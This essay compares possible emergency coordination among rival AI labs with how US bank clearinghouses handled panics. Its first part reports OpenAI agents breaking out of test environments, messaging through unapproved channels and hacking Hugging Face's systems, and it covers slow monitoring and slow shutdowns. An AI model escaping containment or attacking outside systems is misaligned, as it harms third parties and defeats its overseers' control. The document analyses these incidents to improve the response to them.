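# Emergency coordination between rival AI labs and the lessons of the bank clearinghouses

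## What is a dangerous model incident, and what could rival labs do about it together?

Frontier labs are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for customers, researchers and capital, and usually have little reason to act together. A dangerous model incident might give them a reason. In such an incident, an AI model causes serious harm, or turns out to be able to cause it, and somebody has to respond within hours or days. Rival labs train similar models by similar methods, so a failure at one is often a warning for the rest. American banks faced a similar problem between the 1850s and 1914. They had no central bank to turn to in a panic, so competing banks rescued each other through private associations called clearinghouses, which critics later accused of acting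 as cartels.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On September 20 another OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment. Both times, models that OpenAI was training or testing found gaps in the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

The dates below for the July breach come from the technical report that OpenAI released on August 26, except July 16, which comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

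| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and some forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test of hacking skill; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5–7 | After an outage and a new alert, OpenAI takes the affected service offline, tells JFrog, the maker of the software, about a flaw in it, and resumes testing. |
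| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. It has told law enforcement and does not know whose model was responsible. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| July 19 | Another alert reaches OpenAI's security staff, who begin stopping the tests. |
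| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and connect their investigations. |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits its part publicly. |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the family of models involved, then finds one more version and shuts that down too. |

The accounts agree where they overlap. Hugging Face described an intrusion that spread through its systems over a weekend, which is consistent with the date of July 11, a Saturday. METR (2026) investigated the models' behaviour with Redwood Research, another research group. It counted roughly 1,200 agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in contact with each other when each should have been working alone. Of these, 700 joined the attack.

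OpenAI's staff had an alert on June 27 and began the final shutdown 22 days later. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Hugging Face found the intruder before OpenAI knew that its models had attacked anyone. The two companies were already talking on July 17, but about the wrong question. They connected the intrusion to OpenAI's models three days later, when OpenAI found credentials among its agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced.

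OpenAI noticed the September escape much faster but was slow to stop it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, drew the timings from OpenAI's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first got a query out, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that responders to its highest-priority alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was in that class, staff overran the limit by about two hours.

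The alerts of June 27, July 5, July 19 and September 20 all came on weekends, so any emergency plan between companies would have to work with whoever is on call then.

After each incident OpenAI stopped some of its work. In July it cut off research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Late that month it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) described this as OpenAI's first pause in development over safety. On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the breach, might have hacking ability that the company's safety policy rated "Critical", the level at which it had committed to pause. Astra is an example of the other kind of dangerous model incident, in which developers discover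 the capability before anyone is harmed. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

The September pause went further, covering training, evaluations and all use of tools by the most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, quoted the company as saying that before resuming, it had to validate that it had closed the gap and then attack its own system again to look for others. Training restarted on October 1, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though OpenAI had said it would not resume training the model that escaped.

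The people affected learned of these events at very different speeds. In August, OpenAI volunteered to the White House that it would delay Astra's release, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had got around restrictions on a Medicare statistics site in June. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It defended itself partly by saying that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, Fortune (2026) reported.

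### What other labs could have done

OpenAI's pauses applied only to OpenAI. Other labs could have joined the response by sharing threat intelligence or fixes, or by agreeing to a joint pause.

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, weaknesses or dangerous capabilities that helps another firm protect itself. Labs could have shared it at two points in July. On July 6 OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software. If it had also warned other labs that day, they could have checked whether they used the software and whether their own models had found the same way out. From July 16, Hugging Face was looking for an attacker that could have been almost any capable model, run by almost anyone. Each lab could have searched its own records for traffic to Hugging Face and reported the result, even if it found nothing. OpenAI found its link to the attack only because a separate alert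 happened to lead there.

Such a search could have turned up incidents at OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic has since admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, as TechSpot noted. Incidents can also pass from one lab to another. OpenAI has described tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found and used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

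A joint pause is an agreement between labs to stop a named activity, such as deploying a kind of model, until a stated danger is dealt with. Here, labs that relied on the affected software could have agreed to stop only their hacking tests on models with safeguards turned down, until JFrog had a patch. Other labs would have needed to know which of their tests fitted that description, and to have someone with the authority to stop them at a weekend. They would also have needed some reason to believe that everyone else had stopped, which looks like the hardest requirement to meet. OpenAI had reported the whole model family shut down by July 23, but six days later it found another version still running, even though it was searching its own machines and had every incentive to be thorough. A rival checking from outside would have had far less information.

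Sharing fixes means passing on whatever removes a weakness or limits the damage. In the easy cases, the fix goes through a software vendor. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped it test the patches, which anyone else who runs the software can install. In the autumn, OpenAI's testing also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI reported the flaw.

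No common vendor can fix weaknesses in the models themselves for every lab. OpenAI later found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if the company had been running it on those tests. It also found that the instructions and software it wraps around ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A rival could learn something from the published results, but to use the fixes quickly it would want the working details, which are part of what OpenAI sells.

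Hugging Face also needed a model that would help it analyse the attack. Its staff first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company fell back on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Labs with suitable models could have given a verified victim access to them immediately. After learning that its own models had carried out the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access, which it announced on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

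### Sharing, reporting, responding and pacing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) tries to distinguish three activities that people often treat as one. The Forum (FMF) is the industry body through which six large US developers share safety and security information, under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. In its scheme, information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, with firms exchanging findings in anticipation of future risks, whether or not an incident has occurred. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law usually requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it in real time.

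By these definitions, OpenAI was responding to an incident when it stopped the tests on July 19, and sharing information when it voluntarily told the White House about Astra, although the recipient was a government. The FMF brief includes rival developers as partners in information sharing. For incident response, it lists a company's internal teams and the affected parties, supported by outside lawyers, technical consultants, government agencies and "sector-specific bodies". It gives competing labs no operational role in the hours when a joint pause or a shared repair would be most useful. Two days later, at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, the Frontier Model Forum said that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

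A joint pause also differs from pacing, a general slowing of AI development over months or years. A joint pause stops a named activity because of a known danger, until a set condition is met. OpenAI blurred the two in August when it called its two-week stop "pacing". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, used the word more broadly. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she takes pacing to mean that labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or under compulsion, rather than delay for a fixed period. A lab could sensibly agree to a joint pause while opposing the slowdown that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies have petitioned for.

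### Why a rival might hold back

Stopping is expensive even when a company does it alone. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would need roughly a fifth as much computing as the models being monitored. A rival with no incident of its own would take on costs and delays because of another company's accident, and would have to decide before it knew the facts. On July 16, for example, nobody outside OpenAI could have known which tests were worth stopping.

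Secrecy also discourages labs from warning each other, because a useful warning may reveal what a lab is training, how it tests its models and where its defences are weak. The model mainly responsible for the July breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. On July 29, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the victim's 23-page account with the few points OpenAI had offered by then. OpenAI's full report took another four weeks. OpenAI surely needed some of that time to investigate, but a company that hesitates to tell the public about a breach will be at least as reluctant to tell its competitors.

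Liability is another obstacle. A lab that warns others creates a record of what it knew and when, and regulators, customers or injured third parties may later use that record against it. The Hugging Face breach has already led to a Senate investigation. The FMF warned in its brief that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or competitive disadvantage. It also advised against rules that would impose a duty to report merely for taking part in a sharing forum, because companies would then share less.

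The fear of losing the lead is probably the hardest to remove. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks falling behind. A lab would lose much less ground in a three-day pause than in a six-month one, so the dilemma should be milder in an emergency. It would still exist, because a lab can suspect that a competitor is exaggerating a danger or will use the pause to catch up.

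### What antitrust law adds

Even labs that want to cooperate have to consider section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 US law that forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Because the offence requires an agreement, OpenAI could halt its own training in July and September without raising any question under section 1, but agreeing the same halt with Anthropic and Google would raise one. Violations can be crimes, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Plaintiffs have already filed an antitrust suit over AI leaders' talk of slowing down.

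Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the statute as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. If competitors agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, courts apply the per se rule and condemn the agreement without hearing the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which makes it much harder for a plaintiff to win. They examine the market and weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

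The outcome could therefore depend on which test a court applies. Sharing details of an attack or a patch looks like ordinary security work, and a court would most likely apply the rule of reason unless the labs also discussed prices or launch dates. A joint pause is legally riskier. Rivals who agree to withhold a product are limiting output, and courts have traditionally treated such agreements much like price-fixing, because scarcity raises prices. The labs would want the rule of reason because it would at least let them offer a justification for the pause. Even then, only benefits to competition count, and public safety is not obviously one of them.

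### Why compare labs with banks?

The clearinghouse banks faced most of these difficulties at once. They were competitors, and one bank's failure could start runs on the others within a day. Their clearinghouses settled members' claims on each other every day, so the staff, the rules and the habit of dealing with rivals were in place before a panic began. In a crisis, a clearinghouse could issue loan certificates, temporary paper that a member received against collateral and that other members accepted in place of cash. The banks could also agree to suspend payments, limiting the exchange of deposits for cash while staying open for other business. This is the closest historical precedent for a joint pause. Firms outside the arrangement could undo it or be harmed by it; in New York in 1907 these were chiefly the trust companies, lightly regulated rivals of the banks. The comparison with AI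 labs is weakest on measurement. A clearinghouse committee could put a dollar value on a troubled bank's assets and lend against them, but labs have no agreed way to measure the danger of a model or to post collateral for its good behaviour. Labs also have no daily settlement that forces them to deal with each other before an emergency.

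## How did bank clearinghouses fight panics?

The New York Clearing House opened in 1853 to save the city's banks time in settling payments with one another, and its emergency powers grew out of that daily work. Cannon's *Clearing-House Methods and Practices* (1910), written for a congressional commission, describes its rules. Cannon was a New York banker who sat on the committee that issued emergency loans in 1907, so he knew the system firsthand and was inclined to admire it.

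### Daily clearing

People often deposit checks at a different bank from the check writer's, and their bank then has to collect the money from the writer's bank. Before 1853, New York's banks sent porters to each other with bundles of checks, and five or six porters might arrive at the same counter together. The banks settled their debts only on Fridays, and some exploited the delay. As Cannon describes it, a bank would owe $2,000 or $3,000 to each of thirty others and lend out the roughly $100,000 this gave it. It would borrow on Thursday to settle on Friday, and owe the other banks again by Saturday.

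A clearinghouse lets banks pay only the differences between what they owe each other. *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913* (Hoag, 2016) illustrates this with two banks. If Bank A owes Bank B $100 and Bank B owes Bank A $300, a single payment of $200 from B to A settles both debts. The saving grows with the number of banks, because each bank settles one net balance with all the others combined. On the first day of clearing, October 11, 1853, just over 50 banks exchanged $22.6 million of checks and other claims in a Wall Street basement and needed only $1.3 million, less than 6% of the total, to settle them.

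By 1909 member banks exchanged checks in a strict daily routine. At ten each morning the manager sounded a gong, and clerks from the banks walked round the room in step, leaving at each bank's desk a package of the checks it had to pay. The circuit took ten minutes. Other clerks then added up what their banks owed, and the manager usually had matching totals within 45 minutes. Banks that owed a balance brought it in by half past one. No bank could collect what it was due until every debtor had paid.

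Between the morning exchange and the afternoon payment, each creditor bank was in effect lending to the debtors, and the clearinghouse did not guarantee payment. Its constitution limited its responsibility to distributing whatever the manager received. If a debtor failed in those few hours, the banks that had exchanged checks with it had to advance the missing cash, according to Hoag. Gorton and Tallman (2016), in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?*, trace the clearinghouse's later role as a supervisor to this exposure, which meant members had to care whether their competitors were solvent.

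### Why a run on one bank spread to sound ones

A bank lends out most of its deposits. Members of the New York clearinghouse had an understanding that they would hold cash equal to a quarter of their deposits, which was ample for ordinary withdrawals but far too little if all depositors wanted their money at once. To raise more, a bank had to call in loans early or sell assets at whatever price it could get. The Cato Institute's *Are Banks Obsolete* describes the depositors' position as a prisoner's dilemma. As a group, they would do better to leave their money in the bank, but each is safer withdrawing before the others.

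Depositors did not know which banks were weak, so they could not run on those alone. *The Development of Opacity in U.S. Banking* (Gorton 2013) links their ignorance to the shift from banknotes to deposits. Before the Civil War, banks issued their own notes. Dealers bought these at discounts that varied with the issuer, and newspapers printed the discounts, so anyone could see which banks the dealers distrusted. A check is a claim on one person's account, and dealers could not trade checks profitably. Depositors could learn little from share prices either. Gorton and Tallman report that a large historical dataset of actively traded New York stocks contains no banks after 1872.

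Members published weekly totals for their loans, cash and deposits, but a total for loans does not show which borrowers will repay. This ignorance was useful in normal times, because people accepted deposits at face value without arguing over the quality of the bank, but it hurt sound banks in a panic. Gorton and Tallman think panics began when depositors got unexpected news that a recession was coming. Depositors could infer that some banks would fail but not which ones, so it made sense to withdraw from any of them.

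Banks also ran on each other. Country banks kept part of their reserves on deposit in New York and other large cities, and demanded them back when they were frightened. Cannon notes that after earlier panics many of the packages of currency came back unopened, which means the country banks had never needed that money.

### Examining a suspect member

When a rumour concerned a single bank, the clearinghouse could inspect its books. In New York, the clearing-house committee did this. Its members were five bankers elected each year by the member banks. The committee was examining banks by the 1870s, and an 1884 amendment to the clearinghouse's constitution confirmed that it could examine any member when it saw fit. It could also demand securities to cover what the member might owe at the clearing. An examination could be finished within hours. In October 1907 examiners went into the Mercantile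 National Bank after closing time, and at midnight the clearinghouse announced that the bank was solvent.

The public learned only the committee's verdict. In November 1881 the committee examined the Tradesmen's National Bank and gave the newspapers a certificate calling it "entirely sound and its capital unimpaired". According to the committee's minutes, this calmed the public at once. The minutes from five days later record that the examiners had privately told the bank's officers that many of its assets were weak, and that it had lent too much to its own officers and against its own shares. The committee warned that disaster would surely follow unless the management reformed. The certificate may have been literally true, since the examiners did find the capital intact, but a depositor who read it would have thought much better of the bank than they did. Any group that vouches for its own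 members has a reason to be reassuring, and that would apply to AI labs as much as to banks.

Examining a bank's condition was useful when only one or two institutions were in trouble. Gorton and Tallman count only 13 special examinations in the five panics between 1873 and 1907, and five of those examinations were at banks outside the clearinghouse. When depositors were withdrawing from every bank in the city, the members needed a way to meet more withdrawals with the cash they had.

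### Issuing loan certificates

New York's clearinghouse banks agreed on an emergency measure in November 1860, when Abraham Lincoln's election had frightened lenders. They resolved that a committee of five could accept assets from any bank that wanted help and issue it certificates for up to 75% of the assets' value. The bank could use the certificates to pay what it owed at the clearinghouse, and the creditor banks had to take them. Once three-quarters of the members agreed, the resolution bound them all.

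Later panics followed the same pattern. The members met, voted to issue certificates and appointed a loan committee. At the height of a panic, the committee met daily between the morning exchange and the afternoon settlement, so a bank knew exactly how much it owed before deciding how much to borrow. The committee valued the collateral and could ask for more or better collateral. In 1907, 73% of the collateral it handled was commercial paper (businesses' promises to pay). A bank would have struggled to sell this paper to strangers in a panic, but a committee of local bankers could judge its value.

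The borrowing bank paid interest on each certificate to whichever member held it. In New York, certificates circulated only among members, who risked a $100 fine for using them for anything except settlement. Clearinghouses in some other cities eventually issued small-denomination notes that the public could spend.

Hoag shows that member banks made these loans to one another. The clearinghouse was not quite acting as a central bank, because it had no funds to lend and kept none of the interest. The lender was the member that was owed cash that afternoon and accepted a certificate instead. If that member owed money at the next day's clearing, it could pass the certificate on to a third bank, which then became the lender.

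Certificates also made it safer for banks to keep lending. A bank that lends in a panic is likely to lose cash, because its borrowers write checks that other people deposit at other banks. The bank then owes money at the clearing, while its more cautious rivals collect. It could pay what it owed in certificates and keep its cash. Hoag finds that willingness to lend varied widely in 1893, when 11 of the New York clearinghouse's 64 members increased their loans and the other 53 cut theirs.

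### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented, but the terms are close to New York's in 1907. A bank owes $600,000 at the clearing. It has the cash but expects its depositors to withdraw it. It pledges assets that the loan committee values at $1,000,000 and receives $750,000 in certificates. It settles its debt with $600,000 of these, keeps the $600,000 in cash for its depositors, and puts the remaining certificates in its safe. Some weeks later the bank fails anyway, and the collateral sells for half the committee's valuation.

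| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Collateral pledged, at the committee's valuation | $1,000,000 |
| Certificates issued, at 75% | $750,000 |
| Certificates that other members now hold | $600,000 |
| Unused certificates, which the committee cancels | $150,000 |
| Proceeds from selling the collateral | $500,000 |
| Shortfall for members to share | $100,000 |
| Payment by a member with a 5% share | $5,000 |

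The calculation leaves out unpaid interest and assumes that the failed bank has nothing else to contribute. New York's members shared losses in proportion to capital and surplus, roughly the owners' own money in each bank. A member with 5% of the surviving banks' total would therefore pay $5,000. If that member held all $600,000 of the certificates, the agreement would save it $95,000. Boston divided losses by how much each bank had sent to the clearinghouse over the previous year, so a member with 5% of the capital but 8% of the amount sent would pay $8,000.

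Until the bank fails, borrowing costs it $3,000 a month at 6% a year. It owes interest on all $750,000 of its certificates but earns interest on the $150,000 it has kept, so it pays only for the $600,000 it has used.

In this example, the collateral could have lost 40% of its value before the other members lost anything. Cannon reports that the New York clearinghouse redeemed about $270 million of certificates from 1860 onward without a loss, though in Philadelphia two failed banks left $170,000 of the 1890 issue outstanding.

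The failed bank's remaining depositors fare worse. Depositors who withdrew in time received an extra $600,000 in cash, but the pledged assets are gone. Under Philadelphia's rules, a defaulting bank's collateral went first to redeeming its certificates and then to paying its other debts to members, so ordinary depositors could claim only what was left.

### Pooling cash reserves

Certificates stopped cash from moving between banks, but depositors could still withdraw it. A few large New York banks held most of the deposits made by banks elsewhere, so they lost the most cash when there was panic in the country's interior.

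In 1860 and 1873, the New York clearinghouse dealt with this by pooling its members' reserves. The 1860 resolution declared the members' specie, their gold and silver coin, "a common fund for mutual aid and protection". The committee could take specie from banks with plenty and supply it to banks that were running short. It needed current figures to do this, so every member reported its loans, deposits, certificates and specie each morning before business began.

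Reserve pooling was the most generous of the clearinghouse's devices and the first that its members gave up. New York did not pool reserves after 1873, and Hoag found no direct evidence that other cities ever did. He cites two explanations from the historian O. M. W. Sprague for why New York stopped. Some members had accepted special deposits that were not subject to joint oversight, so they were not contributing on equal terms. Cautious banks also came to feel that they were subsidising reckless ones, which took more risk before a crisis and expected help when it came. Pooling drew most heavily on the members that had prepared best.

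### Publishing only combined accounts

In a panic, depositors would have used each bank's weekly figures to find the weakest bank and run on it, then on the next weakest. New York's clearinghouse therefore stopped publishing these figures and released only combined totals for its members. It withheld the individual figures from September 22 to December 8 in 1873 and for a single week in 1884, even though state law called for publication. The chairman of the loan committee argued in 1884 that the certificates had so changed the banks' relations with each other that separate figures would give a false impression.

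The clearinghouse also kept the names of borrowers secret. Newspapers reported the total value of certificates, but businessmen tried and failed to find out which banks had taken them. A few names got out in 1890, although members felt honour-bound not to reveal them.

Strong banks could help hide weak ones by borrowing certificates they did not need. Some seem to have done so, since by Hoag's count about a quarter of the banks that borrowed certificates in 1884 and 1893 were net lenders, holding more of other banks' certificates than they had issued themselves. Cannon claims that almost every New York member borrowed this way as a matter of course until 1907. This seems exaggerated, as Gorton and Tallman cite research by Moen and Tallman which found that borrowing was never universal.

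This kind of secrecy suits banks better than it would AI labs. A run can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived, so hiding the bank's name may prevent the harm, whereas hiding which lab has a dangerous model does not make the model safer.

### Suspending payments

If the cash still drained away, banks suspended currency payments. Customers could pay each other by check, but could withdraw only small sums or none. On September 25, 1873, the members of Cincinnati's clearinghouse agreed in writing not to pay currency on checks "except for small sums", at each bank's discretion. Instead, they would certify a customer's check, guaranteeing that the money was in the account, and other banks would accept it through the clearinghouse. Boston's members voted to suspend currency payments two days later.

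It is less clear how banks in New York suspended payments. Hoag writes that banks usually announced suspension together at the clearinghouse. Gorton and Tallman, who used the New York association's minutes, say that the association never organised or announced a suspension in the panics from 1873 onward. In their account, once one or more large banks stopped paying out cash, the rest had to follow because nobody was depositing cash with them any more. Suspension was therefore a formal agreement in some cities, but in New York it was probably closer to a chain reaction. Suspension was also illegal, though the authorities did not enforce the law.

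When banks suspended cash payments, the price of currency became an unplanned measure of public confidence. People who needed cash bought it with certified checks, and at a bad moment might pay $1.05 in checks for $1.00 in currency. The 5% premium reflected doubt about the clearinghouse banks as a group, since figures for individual banks were no longer available. The premium fell as fear faded. Gorton and Tallman find that banks resumed cash payments only after it had reached zero, and that figures for individual banks reappeared about a month later. The premium gave the banks a public signal of when it was safe to resume, which AI labs that agreed to a joint pause would have to create for themselves.

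### Why competitors accepted this

These arrangements required banks to accept certificates instead of cash from rivals, and to share the losses if those rivals failed. The banks agreed partly because they already dealt with each other every morning. A bank due to receive money on Monday might owe it on Tuesday, and would then want others to accept its certificates. Refusing to help would also have given a bank little protection, because a big failure would have set off runs on all of them. After the panic of 1884, a committee of the New York clearinghouse said that in a serious disturbance each member was "involuntarily compelled to make common cause with every other member".

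Because the banks shared losses, they could tolerate holding a weak bank's certificates. Without that guarantee, each creditor would have had to judge the borrower within hours and with poor information, and would often have sensibly insisted on cash.

Banks that took certificates paid the lenders interest of 5% to 10% a year. Clearinghouses tried to set the rate high enough that banks would retire their certificates as soon as the emergency was over. In 1893, the New Orleans clearinghouse went further and barred any bank that had taken certificates from making new loans until it had redeemed them all.

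The right to inspect gave members some assurance that they were not supporting a bank that was bound to fail. But banks disliked letting competitors see their books. Chicago's clearinghouse found a way around this in 1906 by hiring a permanent examiner with five assistants. He gave his full report to the bank's president for its directors and locked a copy in the clearinghouse vault. The committee of rival bankers heard only a short summary, unless he had found something unusual. Several cities copied the idea. New York's banks discussed appointing an examiner once or twice, but enough of them objected to stop it. Chicago's method could interest AI labs, which are just as reluctant to show competitors their work.

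The threat of expulsion backed these measures. Two committees acting together could suspend a member immediately, and a majority of all the members could expel it. Leaving under pressure signaled that a bank was weak. One writer in 1903, whom Gorton and Tallman quote, thought it "essentially the same thing as to close its doors". The New York clearinghouse suspended the Chemical National Bank for three months for refusing to accept loan certificates.

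The threat of expulsion worked only on firms that wanted to belong. In 1903, the New York clearinghouse told trust companies using its services that they had to hold more cash, and nearly all of them then stopped using the services. Members could also use the threat for purposes that had nothing to do with panics. From 1899, the clearinghouse threatened to fine or expel any bank that charged customers less than a set minimum for collecting out-of-town checks, a rule that looks like the work of a cartel.

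### Did the banks become a single firm?

The economist Gary Gorton proposed an influential theory of clearinghouses in a 1985 article and developed it with Mullineaux in *The Joint Production of Confidence* (1987). According to the theory, the shift from banknotes to deposits left the public without note dealers' assessments of each bank. Clearinghouses filled the gap by monitoring their members and controlling what managers could do. In effect, they regulated the banks, which kept a dollar on deposit worth a dollar in coin.

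Clearinghouses tightened this control during a panic. Banks that normally competed began to take instructions from a committee, which decided whose assets were good enough and who could borrow. Loan certificates spread the risk, so depositors had less reason to care which bank held their money. Gorton, quoted by Hoag, describes the clearinghouse turning into "a single, firm-like organization" led by the clearinghouse committee. The members resumed competing when the panic ended.

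Hoag thinks this goes too far. If the banks had really merged, each would have been liable for all the others' debts. He finds evidence only that they guaranteed the loan certificates, which were a small part of what any bank owed. In the example above, the surviving members must provide $100,000 for certificate holders, but they owe the failed bank's depositors nothing. Members put all their cash under common control only in the two episodes of pooling.

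The two accounts can be reconciled. Gorton's describes how the banks made decisions, and the rules support it. The loan committee had real authority over members because it could refuse their collateral, demand more of it and require them to accept each other's paper. Hoag has the better evidence on who bore the losses.

His best case is the Metropolitan National Bank, which borrowed more than $7 million in certificates in 1884 and failed that November. Cannon dates the redemption of that panic's last certificates to September 23, 1884, but the clearinghouse's manager gave September 23, 1886 as the date for the Metropolitan's. In the meantime, the loan committee held on to the bank's railroad bonds, hoping their price would recover. Hoag found no sign in the minutes that the committee asked the other members for money to pay the certificate holders. The guarantee meant that the holders would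 eventually be repaid, but they had to wait almost two years after the failure.

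## When did clearinghouse cooperation work, and when did it break down?

New York's clearinghouse issued loan certificates in six crises between 1873 and 1914. The city's banks kept paying cash to their depositors in 1884, 1890 and 1914, but they suspended payments in 1873, 1893 and 1907, and the 1907 suspension lasted more than two months. The rules for certificates barely changed over those forty years, so they can't explain why some panics ended in weeks and others spread across the country.

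### The six crises in figures

| Crisis | Opening shock | First certificates in New York | Total issue | Suspension of payments | Last certificates redeemed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | Jay Cooke & Co. closes, Sept 18 | Sept 22 (4 days) | $26.6 million | About Sept 24 to Nov 1 | Jan 14, 1874 (16 weeks) |
| 1884 | Metropolitan National Bank closes, May 14 | May 15 (1 day) | $24.9 million | None | July 1 (7 weeks), except the Metropolitan's |
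| 1890 | Decker, Howell & Co. fails, Nov 11 | Nov 12 (1 day) | $16.65 million | None | Feb 7, 1891 (12 weeks) |
| 1893 | National Cordage fails, early May | June 21 (about 7 weeks) | $41.5 million | Early August to early September | Nov 1 (19 weeks) |
| 1907 | Knickerbocker Trust closes, Oct 22 | Oct 26 (4 days) | $101 million | Late October to early January | Mar 28, 1908 (22 weeks) |
| 1914 | Stock exchange closes, July 31 | Aug 3 (3 days) | About $125 million | None | Nov 28 (17 weeks) |

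The figures for 1873, 1884 and 1890 come from three case studies, each titled *United States*, in Yale University's New Bagehot series on financial crises. The totals for 1893 and 1907 match Cannon's. The dates of suspension are approximate because New York's banks usually suspended payments gradually, without an announcement.

The response times depend on which failure one counts from. The clearinghouse issued certificates nine days after Marine National Bank closed on May 6, 1884. In 1907 the delay would be about ten days if counted from the middle of October, when depositors were already running on the Mercantile National Bank.

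The last column shows roughly when the banks recovered, but it is a poor guide to the wider economy. After the 1873 panic, the country was in depression for five years, and at one point a quarter of New York City's workers had no job. Historians disagree about how severe the 1907 contraction was. Moen and Tallman (1999) ranked its fall in output below those of earlier panics in the period, but *The Panic of 1907*, a later essay by the same two economists, ranks the contraction second only to the Great Depression.

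### 1873: the strong banks pay for the weak

A few New York firms failed on September 8, 1873, and the newspapers hardly noticed. Ten days later Jay Cooke & Co., one of the country's most prestigious merchant banks, closed, and depositors began running on banks across the city. By September 20 several well-known banks had failed and the stock exchange had closed for the first time in its history. New York's banks had lent $199 million, 30% of it in call loans, which a bank can demand back at any moment. Most of the call loans were to stockbrokers. If the banks had all called them in, they would have wrecked the stock market and the value of their own collateral.

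The members voted unanimously on September 20 to issue up to $10 million of certificates. They also agreed to pool their legal tenders, the government's paper money. They doubled the limit on certificates on September 24 and dropped it on September 27.

Unlike certificates, the pool gave banks cash from their rivals that they could use to pay depositors. The Fourth National Bank, one of the city's six largest, told the *New York Times* that it had paid in $800,000 of certificates and received $800,000 in legal tenders.

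According to Sprague, whose history of the panics Yale New Bagehot cites, seven of the largest banks had attracted deposits from country banks by paying interest on them. When the country banks asked for their money back, the seven did not have enough cash. The other members who supplied it had particular reason to mind, because some had refused on principle to pay interest, held few such deposits, and were now rescuing a business they had declined to enter. They went along because they expected the clearinghouse to ban interest on deposits after the crisis. It never did, and New York's banks never pooled their reserves again.

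The pool seems to have worked as a way of spreading cash among its members. Later research summarised by Yale New Bagehot found that banks ended the panic with about as much cash, relative to deposits, as they had held before it, whether or not they had borrowed certificates. But the same research found that the whole system had too little cash to prevent failures, however the members divided it. The members' legal tenders fell from $33.8 million on September 20 to $15.8 million on September 24, and to $5.8 million by October 14. From about September 24 the banks met large withdrawals with certified checks, though they still paid small sums in cash and sent some to banks outside the city.

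The worst of the panic probably lasted longer than Cannon thought. He believed that the certificates, together with a Treasury promise to buy $10 million of government bonds, ended it within three days, but reserves kept falling for another three weeks. The bond purchases did little for other banks because savings banks received most of the money and hoarded it. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, concluded in 1884 that the certificates had arrived too late to restore confidence. The clearinghouse's manager made a similar point that year, saying that in 1873 "the banks waited three days, until the crash came".

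### 1884 and 1890: quick help for a few members

In May 1884 three large members of the clearinghouse were in trouble, and it treated them differently. Marine National closed on May 6 after a brokerage that owed it money failed. Examiners found wrongdoing at the bank, and the clearinghouse publicly refused to help. Second National closed briefly on May 13 after news that $3.2 million had gone missing. On May 14 depositors ran on the Metropolitan National Bank, which suspended payments. The clearinghouse members met that day, voted to issue certificates, and sent examiners to see whether the Metropolitan's assets could support a loan. The Metropolitan reopened the next day.

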